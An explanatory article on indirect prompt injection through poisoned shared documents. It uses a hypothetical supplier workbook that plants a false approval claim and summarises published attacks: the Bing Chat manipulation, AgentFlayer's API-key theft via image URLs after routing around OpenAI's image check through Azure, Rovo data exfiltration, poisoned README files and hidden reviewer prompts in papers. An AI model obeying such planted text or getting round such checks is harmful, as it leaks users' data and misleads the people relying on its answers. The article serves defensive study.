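# Poisoned shared documents in LLM workflows: how planted instructions persist and spread, and how untrusted text can be kept as data

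## How a shared document reaches a language model

Assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, read spreadsheets, PDFs, wiki pages and email for their users. Many of those files come from outside the organisation, or from a folder that hundreds of colleagues can edit. A *poisoned document* is a file, page or record containing text that someone planted to change what a language model does when reading it. The planted text can be an ordinary English sentence, which takes effect when the model treats it as an instruction. Such a sentence contains no virus and exploits no fault in the software that opens the file.

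Security researchers call this kind of attack *indirect prompt injection*. A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a model. The injection is indirect because the hostile instruction is in material that the user asked the model to process, not in the user's request. Research on the attack began in 2023, largely with web pages and email. Shared office documents add a difficulty because one file can have many readers over several months, and those readers copy parts of it into other files.

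### A supplier's price workbook

In a hypothetical case, a supplier sends a price workbook to a company's procurement team. The first columns hold part numbers, unit prices and delivery times. A cell far to the right, in a column that nobody uses, contains a note instructing any AI assistant that reads the file to describe the supplier as already approved, although the supplier has not passed the company's checks.

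A buyer opens the workbook, looks at the prices and saves the file to a shared folder. Weeks later, the finance department uses an AI assistant to read it and plan a budget, and the legal department does the same to draft a contract. Someone pastes part of the sheet into a wiki page about suppliers, and someone else builds a report template from it. A *carrier* is any document that contains the planted instruction. The workbook is the first carrier, and the wiki page and the template become carriers too if the instruction is copied with the cells.

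### From file to stored passages

*Ingestion* covers everything software does to a file before a model reads it: upload, extraction, splitting and indexing. Upload can be deliberate, as when the buyer attaches the workbook to a question, or it can happen when someone saves a file where an assistant can search. Microsoft lists emails, files, chats and meetings among Copilot's sources, along with the web and whatever the user attaches. The finance analyst may therefore get an answer based on the workbook without ever opening it.

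*Extraction* turns the file into the text that the model receives, and the result depends heavily on the format. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *File inputs*, the software sends a PDF to the model as extracted text, along with page images if the model can process them. From a Word file or a slide deck it sends only the text, leaving out embedded charts and pictures. For a spreadsheet it parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds header information and a summary written by a model. Because the limit applies to rows, it would not exclude a note near the top of the supplier's sheet, even in a distant column. It is harder to predict whether the summary would include the note. ChatGPT Enterprise instead runs code whenever it works with a spreadsheet, and the model receives whatever the code prints, which may or may not include the unused column.

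Extraction can also discard coordinates, fonts and rendering settings. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026), a benchmark of PDFs with hidden instructions, describes how document systems often flatten a PDF into plain text before any safety filter inspects it. White text on a white background then looks like any other sentence. The model reads the parser's output, which may differ from what a person sees on the page.

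Search-based assistants next split the text into passages. OpenAI's *Vector Stores* documentation gives a default length of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring passages. At these settings, most of the text in a long file appears in two passages, and any note shorter than 400 tokens appears whole in at least one. Splitting may also separate the note from the title and headings that surrounded it.

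When a developer adds a file to one of these stores, the software automatically splits it into passages, embeds them and indexes them, according to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide. Embedding turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Indexing makes the passages searchable. Microsoft builds an organisation-wide index of this kind for every Copilot customer from text-based files in SharePoint, its document-storage service. The index takes in new files on shared sites daily and changes to indexed files immediately, and no administrator has to switch it on.

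Microsoft lists Word documents, slides, PDFs, web pages and OneNote files among the file types for this index, but not Excel workbooks. In that system, the copies may reach the model more easily than the original workbook. If the company keeps its wiki on SharePoint, a question about the supplier could match the wiki page by meaning, while the workbook would probably need a keyword match or a user to attach it.

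### From question to answer

*Retrieval* is the automatic search that selects stored passages and adds them to what the model reads. Suppose the finance analyst asks which suppliers the company can order from this quarter. According to the documentation for Assistants, an older OpenAI interface, the software rewrites the question into a better search query and splits a complex question into several searches. It searches by keyword and by meaning, reranks the results, and by default passes up to 20 passages to the model. At 800 tokens each, that is up to 16,000 tokens, much more than the analyst is likely to check. In the vector-store interface, each search result comes with a file name and a similarity score between 0 and 1, which measures how well the passage matches the query, not how trustworthy its author is.

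At this point, Copilot checks permissions and can refer only to work content that the user is already allowed to open. This protects confidential files from the wrong reader, but it doesn't block the supplier's note, because the finance analyst has permission to open the workbook.

The software then assembles the *context*, all the text a model receives for one answer. It consists of the developer's rules, the user's request, and the contents of files and tool results. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, gives the example of a financial assistant. The assistant's context holds a developer's instruction to be helpful and concise, a user's question about a company's quarterly income, and two retrieved documents about that company's results. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (2026), a study of attacks on retrieval systems, reports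 that many applications join documents, labels and instructions into a single natural-language prompt. The company's rules and the supplier's cells therefore reach the model through the same channel, which is why it can mistake one for the other.

The model may then answer directly or make a *tool call*, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out before returning the result. Searching files can be a tool call. With OpenAI's *File search*, the model determines when a search runs, and the hosted software retrieves the material. Other tools send email, edit files or query a database. An *agent* is a system that repeats this cycle, adding each step's result to the context for the next, so a document that enters at the second step can influence an action at the fifth. Even for an ordinary Copilot request, according to Microsoft, the software adds indexed material to the user's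 prompt, sends the enlarged prompt to the model, consults the index again after the model responds, and returns both an answer and a command for the application.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the developer's rules. Researchers mostly assumed this arrangement until Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered hostile text written by someone other than the user. Their paper, *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of *indirect* prompt injection, and the software developer Simon Willison credits them with the term.

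Greshake and colleagues' best-known target was Bing Chat, a Microsoft search assistant that ran on GPT-4. From a sidebar in Microsoft's browser, the assistant could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in a local web page's HTML comments, which browsers do not display. In one session, the user asked about tomorrow's weather. The assistant answered, then began asking personal questions, learned that the user was a journalist, and eventually pressed the user to follow a link. The planted instructions were to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and they specified no technique. The researchers also built a mock application with access to email, an address book and a memory, and demonstrated similar attacks on it.

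These were qualitative demonstrations on models from early 2023, and the mock application read only content the team had prepared. They show that the route exists but provide little evidence of how often it works. The results were also uneven, with injections aimed at a code-completion tool losing much of their effect inside larger programs.

Greshake and colleagues also distinguished ways of delivering the text. An attacker can place it in a source and wait for an assistant to retrieve it, email it to the target, or trick users into pasting it themselves. The supplier's workbook combines the first two. The supplier sent it to procurement, and the assistants in finance and legal found it when they searched the folder.

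Indirect injection differs from *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to violate its safety policies, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines prompt injection by whether the model or application treats attacker-controlled content as instructions. The categories can overlap, since a planted instruction may be meant to cause a jailbreak. The supplier's note is meant only to make the model write a false sentence describing the supplier as approved. That sentence looks harmless, so safety training gives a model no reason to refuse to write it.

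*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when someone inserts or alters examples in the data from which a model learns. Under NIST's distinction, the attacker controls some of the training data in data poisoning, but in indirect injection controls a resource, such as a document or web page, that the model takes in while it runs. The supplier's workbook does not change the model, which behaves normally once the note is out of its context. Usage varies, however. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) applies "knowledge base poisoning" to a hostile document that enters a chatbot's searchable store through a legitimate channel such as a support ticket, although this is indirect injection.

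### What the attacker controls, and to what end

A *threat model* states what a defender assumes an attacker can do. The assumption here is that the attacker can write to one file and nothing else. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* assumes an attacker who can write retrievable text, such as a wiki entry or a support ticket, but cannot modify the model, the developer's rules, the search software or the user's query. The supplier fits this description. It does not know which assistant the company uses, has never seen the assistant's rules, and cannot choose the finance analyst's question, so it can only word the note broadly, without knowing whether it will work.

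*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, notes that the attacker cannot control whether or when an agent reads the planted content. Even if the content reaches the model's context, the attack may fail. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and Qian (2026) built tests to measure how often planted pages appeared in the top ten search results. Without a defence, the rate was 94% under a standard keyword ranking and about 85% under a form of semantic search. In a separate follow-up of 104 cases in which a model generated text, they confirmed no hijacks, even with the defence off. They chose their criterion for a hijack only afterwards, so the result is weak evidence that models resist, but it shows that exposure rates cannot stand in for *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model follows the planted instructions.

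An attack is somewhat more likely to succeed inside a company. The supplier does not have to rely on one person asking a certain question on a certain day, because one poisoned document can affect every user whose query retrieves it. The note can also keep affecting later sessions with no further work by the supplier. A filter that inspects only what users type will not detect it.

What an attacker can gain depends on what the assistant can access. An attacker may want to steal data. Greshake and colleagues described planted text that causes an assistant to pass a user's details to the attacker through a search query, a link or an email. A different note in the workbook might try to extract rival suppliers' quotes from the procurement folder. If the assistant has the necessary tools, an attacker may also try to make it take an action, such as sending a message or changing a record. NIST also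 includes attacks that only disrupt the service, for example by telling a model that it is not allowed to use its search function.

The supplier wants to alter an answer, so the assistant only needs to be able to read the file. The finance analyst asks about the supplier, the assistant reports that the company has approved it, and the analyst puts the order into the budget. Nothing leaves the company's systems, and no unusual command appears in a log. The only sign of the attack is a false statement in a fluent paragraph, and the analyst would have to check the approval records to catch it.

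## What separates data from an instruction

The finance analyst's assistant obeyed a sentence that it should only have read. Preventing that mistake requires a way to decide which sentences an assistant should obey, and the wording of a sentence is not enough to decide this.

Here, an *instruction* is a passage whose author has authority over the assistant for this task, and which stays within that authority. Everything else in the context is *data*. The assistant may quote data, summarise it, compare it with other records or reason from it, but should not follow commands in it. The analyst has authority over the budget question but the supplier has none, so the supplier's note in the workbook is data however it is phrased.

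### Authority rather than grammar

"Send the invoice by Friday" is an instruction when a user types it to an assistant, but it is data when it appears in a customer's email that the user wants summarized. The assistant should report that the customer wants the invoice by Friday, and should send nothing. An instruction also doesn't need an imperative verb. A manager who types "I need that invoice out by Friday" has given an order, and a filter that looked for imperative verbs would miss it while flagging the customer's email.

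Models can mistake data for an instruction even without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model, as an email client and told it never to act on requests found in emails. They then asked it for a summary. One email about a team-building event asked the recipient to confirm receipt, and the model sent the confirmation.

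Some instructions also carry more authority than others. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) describes the usual ranking, in which the developer's rules outrank the user's request, and both outrank instructions in third-party content. Third-party content can offer guidance on how to do the task, but cannot by itself authorise a departure from it. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) applies a similar limit to trusted sources. A company may trust its IT department's wiki, but the user's task and the company's policy still limit which of the wiki's instructions an assistant should follow.

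Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested whether models track what the user has delegated. They built 4,200 pairs of work emails, with the emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one email the clause claimed existing authority, such as a company policy allowing the assistant to reply, and in the other it made a neutral request. In one condition the user asked only for reading tasks such as a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. In the other, the user authorised a reply. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied more than 97% of the time when the user had authorised it. When the user had not, it still replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those claiming authority, so the false claim made little difference. The developer's rules in this test allowed action that matched verifiable company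 policy, which may have encouraged some of the unauthorised replies.

### How a database keeps them apart

Database programmers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and many of them built each command by joining their own text to whatever a visitor had typed into a form. A visitor who typed SQL in place of a name could change the command, an attack known as *SQL injection*. A *parameterised query* prevents this by passing the command and the value separately:

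```
query = "SELECT price FROM parts WHERE supplier = ?"
database.execute(query, [supplier_name])
```

The question mark is a placeholder for one value. The database engine takes the command's structure from the first line, and the value in the second line can only fill the placeholder. The engine doesn't need to detect hostile text, because even if `supplier_name` held a complete SQL command, the engine would only search for a supplier with that name and probably find none.

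### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, published an argument that language models may never have an equivalent fix. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, warned that security staff who treat the two attacks as alike will choose the wrong defences. The argument runs roughly as follows:

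1. A SQL engine handles commands and values by different mechanisms. It carries out commands, and it stores values or uses them in a query.

2. Defenders can enforce that difference. With a parameterised query, the engine can never interpret a value as a command, so the fix removes the cause of the attack.

3. A language model handles all text by one mechanism, which predicts the next token from the tokens so far. It has no inherent distinction between instructions and data.

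4. Detecting injections, training models to favour instructions and marking passages as data all lay a distinction over a technology that does not contain one.

The conclusion is that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection fully, as they can SQL injection.

David C calls it "very possible" in one passage that full mitigation will never come, but elsewhere tells organisations without qualification that the risk will remain. The premises better support the hedged version. A model can learn to do something reliably without having a dedicated mechanism for it. For example, it has no built-in grammar of French but writes grammatical French nearly all the time. That level of reliability may not be enough for security, though, because attackers look for the exceptions.

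### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating the problem as a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) traces the idea to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

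As Hardy explained, the compiler wrote statistics on the company's authority and debugging output on the user's, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority applied to a given write. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have solved the problem, since the directory held other sensitive files. Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would write debugging output only through a capability the user had supplied, so the fix did not require better checks on file names.

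The finance assistant is in a similar position because it reads the supplier's text while it has the analyst's access to company files. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, arguing that nobody can remove the confusion as Hardy did. Hardy's compiler received the user's file name separately from its own, but a model receives the analyst's request and the supplier's note in one context, and its output doesn't reliably show which of them prompted an action.

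The practical advice is to limit what a model can do if it mistakes data for an instruction. David C cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading the supplier's workbook would then be unable to send email or edit the approval records, but a planted instruction could still make it tell the analyst that the supplier is approved.

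### Measuring separation

Separation can be a matter of degree, and Zverev and colleagues proposed a way to measure it. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Each test has a task *s*, some data *d* and a *probe* *x*, a short command unrelated to the task. Their *separation score* compares the model's answers when the probe is in the data with its answers when the probe is in the instructions:

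```
sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]
```

Here *D* measures how much the two distributions of answers differ, and *E* is the average over many tests. A model that joined its two inputs would give the same distribution of answers either way and score 0, while one that never obeyed the data would usually give very different answers and score high.

Nobody can compute this directly, because it requires the probabilities of every possible answer. Zverev and colleagues therefore look for a *witness*, a word that should appear only if the model obeys the probe. In one test, the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains "murder", the model has obeyed the probe. The computable score is:

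```
         tests with the witness when the probe is in the instructions,
         but without it when the probe is in the data
sep  =  ---------------------------------------------------------------
         tests with the witness when the probe is in the instructions
```

A separate *utility score* gives the share of all tests in which the model answers the probe when it is in the instructions.

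Suppose a model takes 100 tests. With the probe in the instructions, it produces the witness in 80. When the probe moves to the data, the witness disappears in 20 of those 80. The separation score is 20/80, or 25%, and the utility score is 80%. Now suppose a weaker model produces the witness in only 30 tests and loses it in 24 of them when the probe moves. Its separation score is 24/30, or 80%, but its utility score is only 30%. The weaker model may look safer partly because it often fails to do two tasks at once.

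In the 2024 results, separation scores without special prompting ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Gemma-2B, a small Google model whose utility was only 36.7%. GPT-4 scored 20.8% for separation and 83.3% for utility. A better prompt raised its separation score to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped generate the test data, which may have given it an advantage. Fine-tuning the seven open models raised their average separation from 37.5% to 95.5% but cut their average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%.

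Those models are now obsolete, and their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform, but researchers still use the measure. It tests for a basic weakness with harmless trivia questions that no attacker has refined, so a high score does not imply resistance to a determined attacker.

### How far the NCSC's argument holds

The premise that databases can separate data from commands is sound, but programmers have to use the separation. SQL engines also accept commands with values pasted into them. According to David C, this is why SQL injection peaked around 2010, long after its discovery. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

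The premise about language models describes their design accurately but leaves out what they learn. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B when it read system prompts and when it read ordinary user messages. They used a statistical measure of distance that is zero when two distributions match. The distance rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at the eighth layer, then fell to 0.76 at the last. The model therefore partly distinguishes the two kinds of text internally, though some of the gap may come from differences in subject and style rather than source.

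Partial separation may be enough for some uses. An occasional hijack does limited damage if a person checks a draft budget against the approval records, but an assistant that pays invoices unattended needs a much lower hijack rate. Shared documents increase the risk because people read them repeatedly. If each reading carried an independent 1% chance of a hijack, 300 readings would give about a 95% chance of at least one. Test results can also understate the danger. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran an automated search that varied the circumstances an attacker claimed, and raised the attack's success rate against an email assistant from under 1% to 96.7%. David C agrees that tolerance for error matters, and advises against using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

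Designers could also change the models themselves. *ASIDE* (2025) describes an architecture that gives data a different internal representation from instructions, which suggests that language models need not start with undifferentiated text. A model that can tell data from instructions must still learn to act on the difference, so the study used the separation score to measure how well the design worked.

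A boundary can instead sit outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, proposes that software treat the model as untrusted and check every action against a policy before carrying it out. David C also recommends safeguards of this kind, so they don't contradict the NCSC's conclusion. With them, a system can be safe in some respects even if its model is not. They are weak in the supplier case because the attack needs only a false sentence in an answer, not a forbidden action.

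### Attempts at a proof

Several papers in 2026 tried to replace the NCSC's "may never" with a mathematical result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that for any system that learns to tell commands from data by content alone, an attacker can find text with a non-zero probability of passing as a trusted instruction. That probability could still be as low as one in a billion. The paper proposes recording each passage's source outside the model, where the attacker cannot forge it.

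Pant and colleagues give a formula for how often even the best possible classifier would mistake the source of a passage, if trusted and untrusted passages were equally common and the classifier saw only the model's internal representations:

```
error = 1/2 × (1 − TV)
```

*TV*, the total variation distance, ranges from 0 (the two sets of representations have the same distribution) to 1 (they do not overlap). At a distance of 0.9, the classifier would err 5% of the time. The sets must overlap at the input to a standard model, because a word such as "send" starts with the same representation whether the analyst or the supplier wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains at deeper layers, where context has altered the representations.

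They then argue that training can cover only finitely many wordings, while an attacker can choose from an effectively unlimited number. Training therefore cannot *guarantee* correct behaviour on every wording. They conclude in the last step of their proof that the model fails on some untested wording. This does not follow, because a model may handle a wording it has never seen.

The paper also studies a narrower property than its title suggests. The property requires that decisions such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool stay the same when someone rewords untrusted text without changing its meaning. A model that obeyed a planted instruction however it was worded would satisfy this requirement. The property does not cover the supplier's attack, because the false statement is ordinary output rather than such a decision. The theorem also does not apply to models that process trusted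 and untrusted text separately, or to systems in which outside software makes the control decisions.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) studied software that rewrites prompts before a model reads them. They assume that the software gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged. If the risk scores in a series of safe prompts rise towards the threshold for "unsafe", the software leaves each prompt unchanged. It must then also leave unchanged the prompt at the end of the series, which is exactly on the threshold, so not every output is strictly safe. This argument guarantees only a borderline failure. Showing that clearly unsafe prompts get through requires further assumptions about how steeply risk rises. The result does not cover retraining, checks on a model's output, or filters that reject a document outright, as many practical filters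 do.

None of these proofs shows how often a particular model will fail. They are a reason to distrust any product that promises complete protection by inspecting text, but they are little help in choosing between an assistant that fails once in ten attempts and one that fails once in ten thousand.

### Documents that a user wants followed

Under the separation score, an ideal model never obeys anything in its data, but office work often requires a model to do so. For example, an engineer may ask an assistant to follow a *runbook*, a written procedure for a technical job such as restoring a database from a backup. The engineer's request gives the steps authority and makes them instructions.

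*Semantic Overlays* (2026) tests a way of marking text as data inside a model. The attacks that still succeeded all involved requests to use the data as instructions. The paper compares such a request to `eval()`, a function that runs whatever text it receives as code. Adding a prohibition did not reliably help. When the researchers told the model to follow a procedure but never to produce a certain string that the procedure called for, the results split four to two across six nearly identical versions of the test.

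Under the definition above, the engineer's request gives the runbook only the authority needed for the job. That covers restarting the database but not emailing the customer list to an outside address. Turning off an alarm is harder to judge, because a real restoration might require it and the engineer may not have read the runbook before handing it over. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this to the way browsers let web pages load code from other sites while restricting what that code can do. Agents are harder to restrict, because users often describe tasks loosely and expect the agent to find further instructions along the way. It is also hard for the software to establish where those instructions came from.

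A template raises the same issue on a smaller scale, because it may contain a direction such as "summarise the quarter's spending here in two sentences". The assistant should follow that direction if the user asks it to complete the template, but should only translate it if the user asks for a German version. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) acknowledges a similar exception, where a user asks an assistant to complete every to-do item in an email. Leftover directions can cause errors even when nobody planted them. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) attributes many real failures to benign fragments such as reminders and formatting hints.

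The report template in the supplier case is riskier than the original workbook because, if someone copied the supplier's note into it, the note sits among genuine directions that the user wants followed. One reasonable rule is that a template may set headings, length, order and tone, but cannot establish facts. A direction to describe a supplier as approved would break that rule, since only the company's own records can support the claim.

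An agent that follows a document too readily can leak private data. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with README files, which explain how to install and use a piece of software. The researchers collected 500 of them from public code repositories, split evenly among five programming languages. One annotator added a harmful step to each file's setup or requirements section, and two others checked that it looked plausible. The team then gave the files to an agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could use a terminal, local files and the network. Each experiment used three random samples of 200 files. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if private data reached an outside server, which happened in up to 85% of trials.

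Direct commands to take the harmful step worked better than suggestions. Moving the step to a linked page slightly increased success at first, but success generally fell when the agent had to follow more than two links, though these comparisons rest on only seven trials per condition. The agent rarely complied when the step was to email a file to someone, even though it often uploaded the same kind of file. In a simulation, four other models called a function that would have leaked data in 46% to 79% of attempts. Those figures are not comparable with the 85%, because no file had to leave the machine.

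Kao and colleagues also gave three of the files to each of 15 people, mostly technical graduate students, and asked them to suggest improvements in clarity. None identified the harmful step, but the task did not mention security, so it tested ordinary reading more than deliberate auditing. A scanner built to find prompt injections flagged 30% of the poisoned files and 30% of the clean ones. When asked only whether a file was safe, GPT-4o flagged 90% of the poisoned files and no clean ones, but it caught only 30% when the harmful step was behind a link. Kao and colleagues conclude that existing detectors are unreliable, which is fair for linked instructions but too sweeping for direct ones.

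The agents in the study are several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The ambiguity would remain, because an agent has to follow the README to install the software. A user who asks for an installation has authorised the steps it requires, which do not include sending private files to a stranger, even if that step seems to fit naturally among the others.

### A false statement with no command

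Suppose the supplier's note contains no instruction to an assistant, only the false sentence "This supplier passed the company's checks in March". The assistant can still mislead the analyst even if it treats the sentence only as data. A parameterised query would not protect a database from this problem either, because it would store a false approval date in the same way as a true one.

Jeong and Xing (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, classify a more elaborate version as a form of indirect prompt injection. In their attacks, hostile data imitates data that the agent trusts, such as a record of a file's origin or the result of a tool call. They found that this worked against both standalone models and complete agents. The supplier's plain sentence is closer to an ordinary lie because its origin isn't disguised, but the analyst may never see that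 the supplier wrote it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Whether the request is legitimate depends on whether that approval is real. They tested whether two of Meta's injection detectors could pick out the emails claiming authority in their paired test. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than chance, as one might expect of tools that examine only the text. An assistant will ignore real approvals if it rejects every such claim, and will be easy to fool if it accepts them all.

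Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that no fixed rule can block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their argument is informal and depends on the assistant being unable to check the claim. In the supplier case, an assistant with access to procurement's approval records could look the supplier up. Without access, it could at least tell the analyst that the claim comes from the supplier's own workbook.

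## Which files carry planted instructions, and what has been found in circulation

The supplier's note is in a spreadsheet, but any file an assistant reads can carry planted text. File formats differ in who can write to them, where text can go unnoticed, and whose assistants read them later.

| Carrier | Who can write to it | Text that people rarely see | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Suppliers, customers, colleagues with edit access | Hidden sheets and columns, cell comments, cells far from the main table | Finance, procurement and legal staff |
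| Word-processor file or PDF | The sender and every later editor | White or tiny text, comments, metadata, the middle of a long file | Anyone who wants a summary |
| Wiki page or ticket | Most employees, and often customers in the case of support tickets | Old comments, collapsed sections, attachments | Staff who search the company's knowledge base |
| Template | A few maintainers, who may have copied it from elsewhere | Placeholder text, notes to the author, headers and footers | Everyone who starts a document from it |
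| Dataset | Whoever fills in the records, sometimes the public | Free-text columns, field descriptions, rows below the first screen | Analysts and automated pipelines |

Extraction drops some of this text. A note in a PDF's metadata has no effect while the software passes only the document's body to the model, but it could get through if the company changes its parser.

### Spreadsheets

A spreadsheet can hold planted instructions far past the last column of data or on a hidden sheet, where someone comparing prices has no reason to look. The screen may show only the first few words of a long note in a "remarks" column. Copying a block of cells in Excel normally includes any hidden columns inside it, so a colleague can pass on a note without seeing it.

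The counts later in this section cover PDFs and web pages, not spreadsheets. The expectation that the supplier's workbook could mislead an assistant is therefore based on how extraction works and on attacks researchers have carried out through other formats.

### Word-processor files and PDFs

In August 2025, researchers at the security company Zenity showed at the Black Hat USA conference that an ordinary-looking document could make ChatGPT leak a user's files (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn*, 2025). Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, demonstrated the attack with a document about company meeting policies, which an attacker would share to the victim's Google Drive. The document contained a 300-word planted prompt in white, size-one text (Schneier, *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*,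 2025).

The victim asked ChatGPT for a summary. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* sets out what the planted text did:

1. It told ChatGPT to abandon the summary and search the victim's Google Drive for API keys, the secret codes that let one program use another.

2. It told ChatGPT to add any keys it found to the web address of an image.

3. ChatGPT's interface loaded the image automatically, which sent the address, including the keys, to a server that the attacker could monitor.

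OpenAI had anticipated the last step, so its software checked each image address before loading it and blocked the first attempt. The researchers then moved the image to Microsoft's Azure storage service, which the check allowed. Azure's logs recorded the full address without the victim having to click on anything.

The examples in the demonstration were fictitious, and Zenity Labs gives no figure for how often the attack worked. One demonstration cannot establish Schneier's conclusion that no AI agent is secure against attacks of this kind. OpenAI could close the route through images without making ChatGPT any better at telling data from instructions. The supplier would not need such a route, because he wants only a false answer.

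Zenity Labs also describes a malicious employee who plants instructions in every document within reach. The employee would not have to send anyone a file, because colleagues would eventually give one of the documents to an AI assistant.

White text hides an instruction from people but does not make a model more likely to follow it. Suppose a supplier puts an instruction in ordinary black type on page 40 of a 60-page contract. Plain-text extraction gives the model the same words it would get from white text, and retrieval can find page 40 as easily as page 1. Few people who ask for a summary will read that far, and a scanner that checks for tiny or colourless fonts will not flag the instruction.

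Attackers sometimes leave the text visible on the web too. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, describes a live page with a command to delete files in plain view. Sewani suggests that the command's author either did not care who saw it or expected nobody to read that part of the page.

### Wikis and tickets

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, can search the company's wiki, Confluence, and its task tracker, Jira. In August 2026 two security firms independently described ways to make Rovo collect internal data and send it to an outside server. The Hacker News (2026) reported that only one of the two routes was confirmed closed.

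The route that may still be open uses an uploaded document. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a file called "Backlog Guide" and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Hidden text in the file makes Rovo gather tickets and Confluence pages, add their contents to a web address, and open it. Rovo does not ask for approval first. Anyone who returns to the chat later sees suggested changes to the tickets but no sign of the theft.

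The attack also worked after an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation. That setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left in place the tool that opens search results.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, and Atlassian acknowledged the report two days later. When PromptArmor published its findings on 5 August, it said the attack still worked. No other source has confirmed that the attack works with web search switched off, and The Hacker News could not establish whether Atlassian had since fixed the problem. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, so it has some interest in publicising such flaws.

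PromptArmor names support tickets as another possible source of hidden text, although its published demonstration used an uploaded file. If tickets work too, the attacker does not need an employee to upload anything. Many companies let any customer open a ticket, and an assistant that searches old tickets to answer a new question would read what the customer wrote.

The other disclosure, Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), used a link rather than a poisoned document. Clicking the link opened Rovo with the attacker's instructions already entered as the user's own request. This is closer to direct injection, and even careful handling of stored files would not have stopped it. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

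### Templates

An instruction planted in a template can reach every document made from it, and people tend to skim placeholder text. The "Backlog Guide" in PromptArmor's test worked somewhat like a template. The user apparently supplied it as guidance for the task, so it was legitimate for Rovo to follow parts of it.

A single edit can put the same instruction on many web pages. A web server sends *headers*, short lines of technical information, ahead of each page, and an operator can add the same line to every page by changing one setting. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found 9,731 instructions that site operators themselves had placed, more than half of them in headers. They covered 7,491 pages on only 179 hosts (roughly, websites), or about 42 pages per host. Most of those operators probably wrote the instruction once. Office templates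 could spread text as efficiently, but the study did not include any.

### Datasets

Khodayari and colleagues found those instructions in Common Crawl, a free dataset of billions of web pages, and anyone who downloads it gets the planted text too. Another 2,124 instructions came from people who had contributed material, such as a job advertisement, to a site run by someone else. If an analyst collects such advertisements into a table, the instructions end up in the description column.

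The risk then depends on what the user asks. An agent asked for the average salary may run code over the numbers without reading any descriptions, while one asked to sort the advertisements by kind of work must read them all. Agents also commonly print the first few rows to learn what a table contains, and a planted sentence in one of those rows would reach the model whatever the user had asked. The figures show that data of this kind contains instructions, but not that any data-analysis agent has obeyed one.

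### Hidden prompts in research papers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their own papers on arXiv, a server where authors post work before or during peer review. Lin (2025) then searched the web for known phrases and identified 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper, in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*. Ten contained only an instruction to give a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three specified which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

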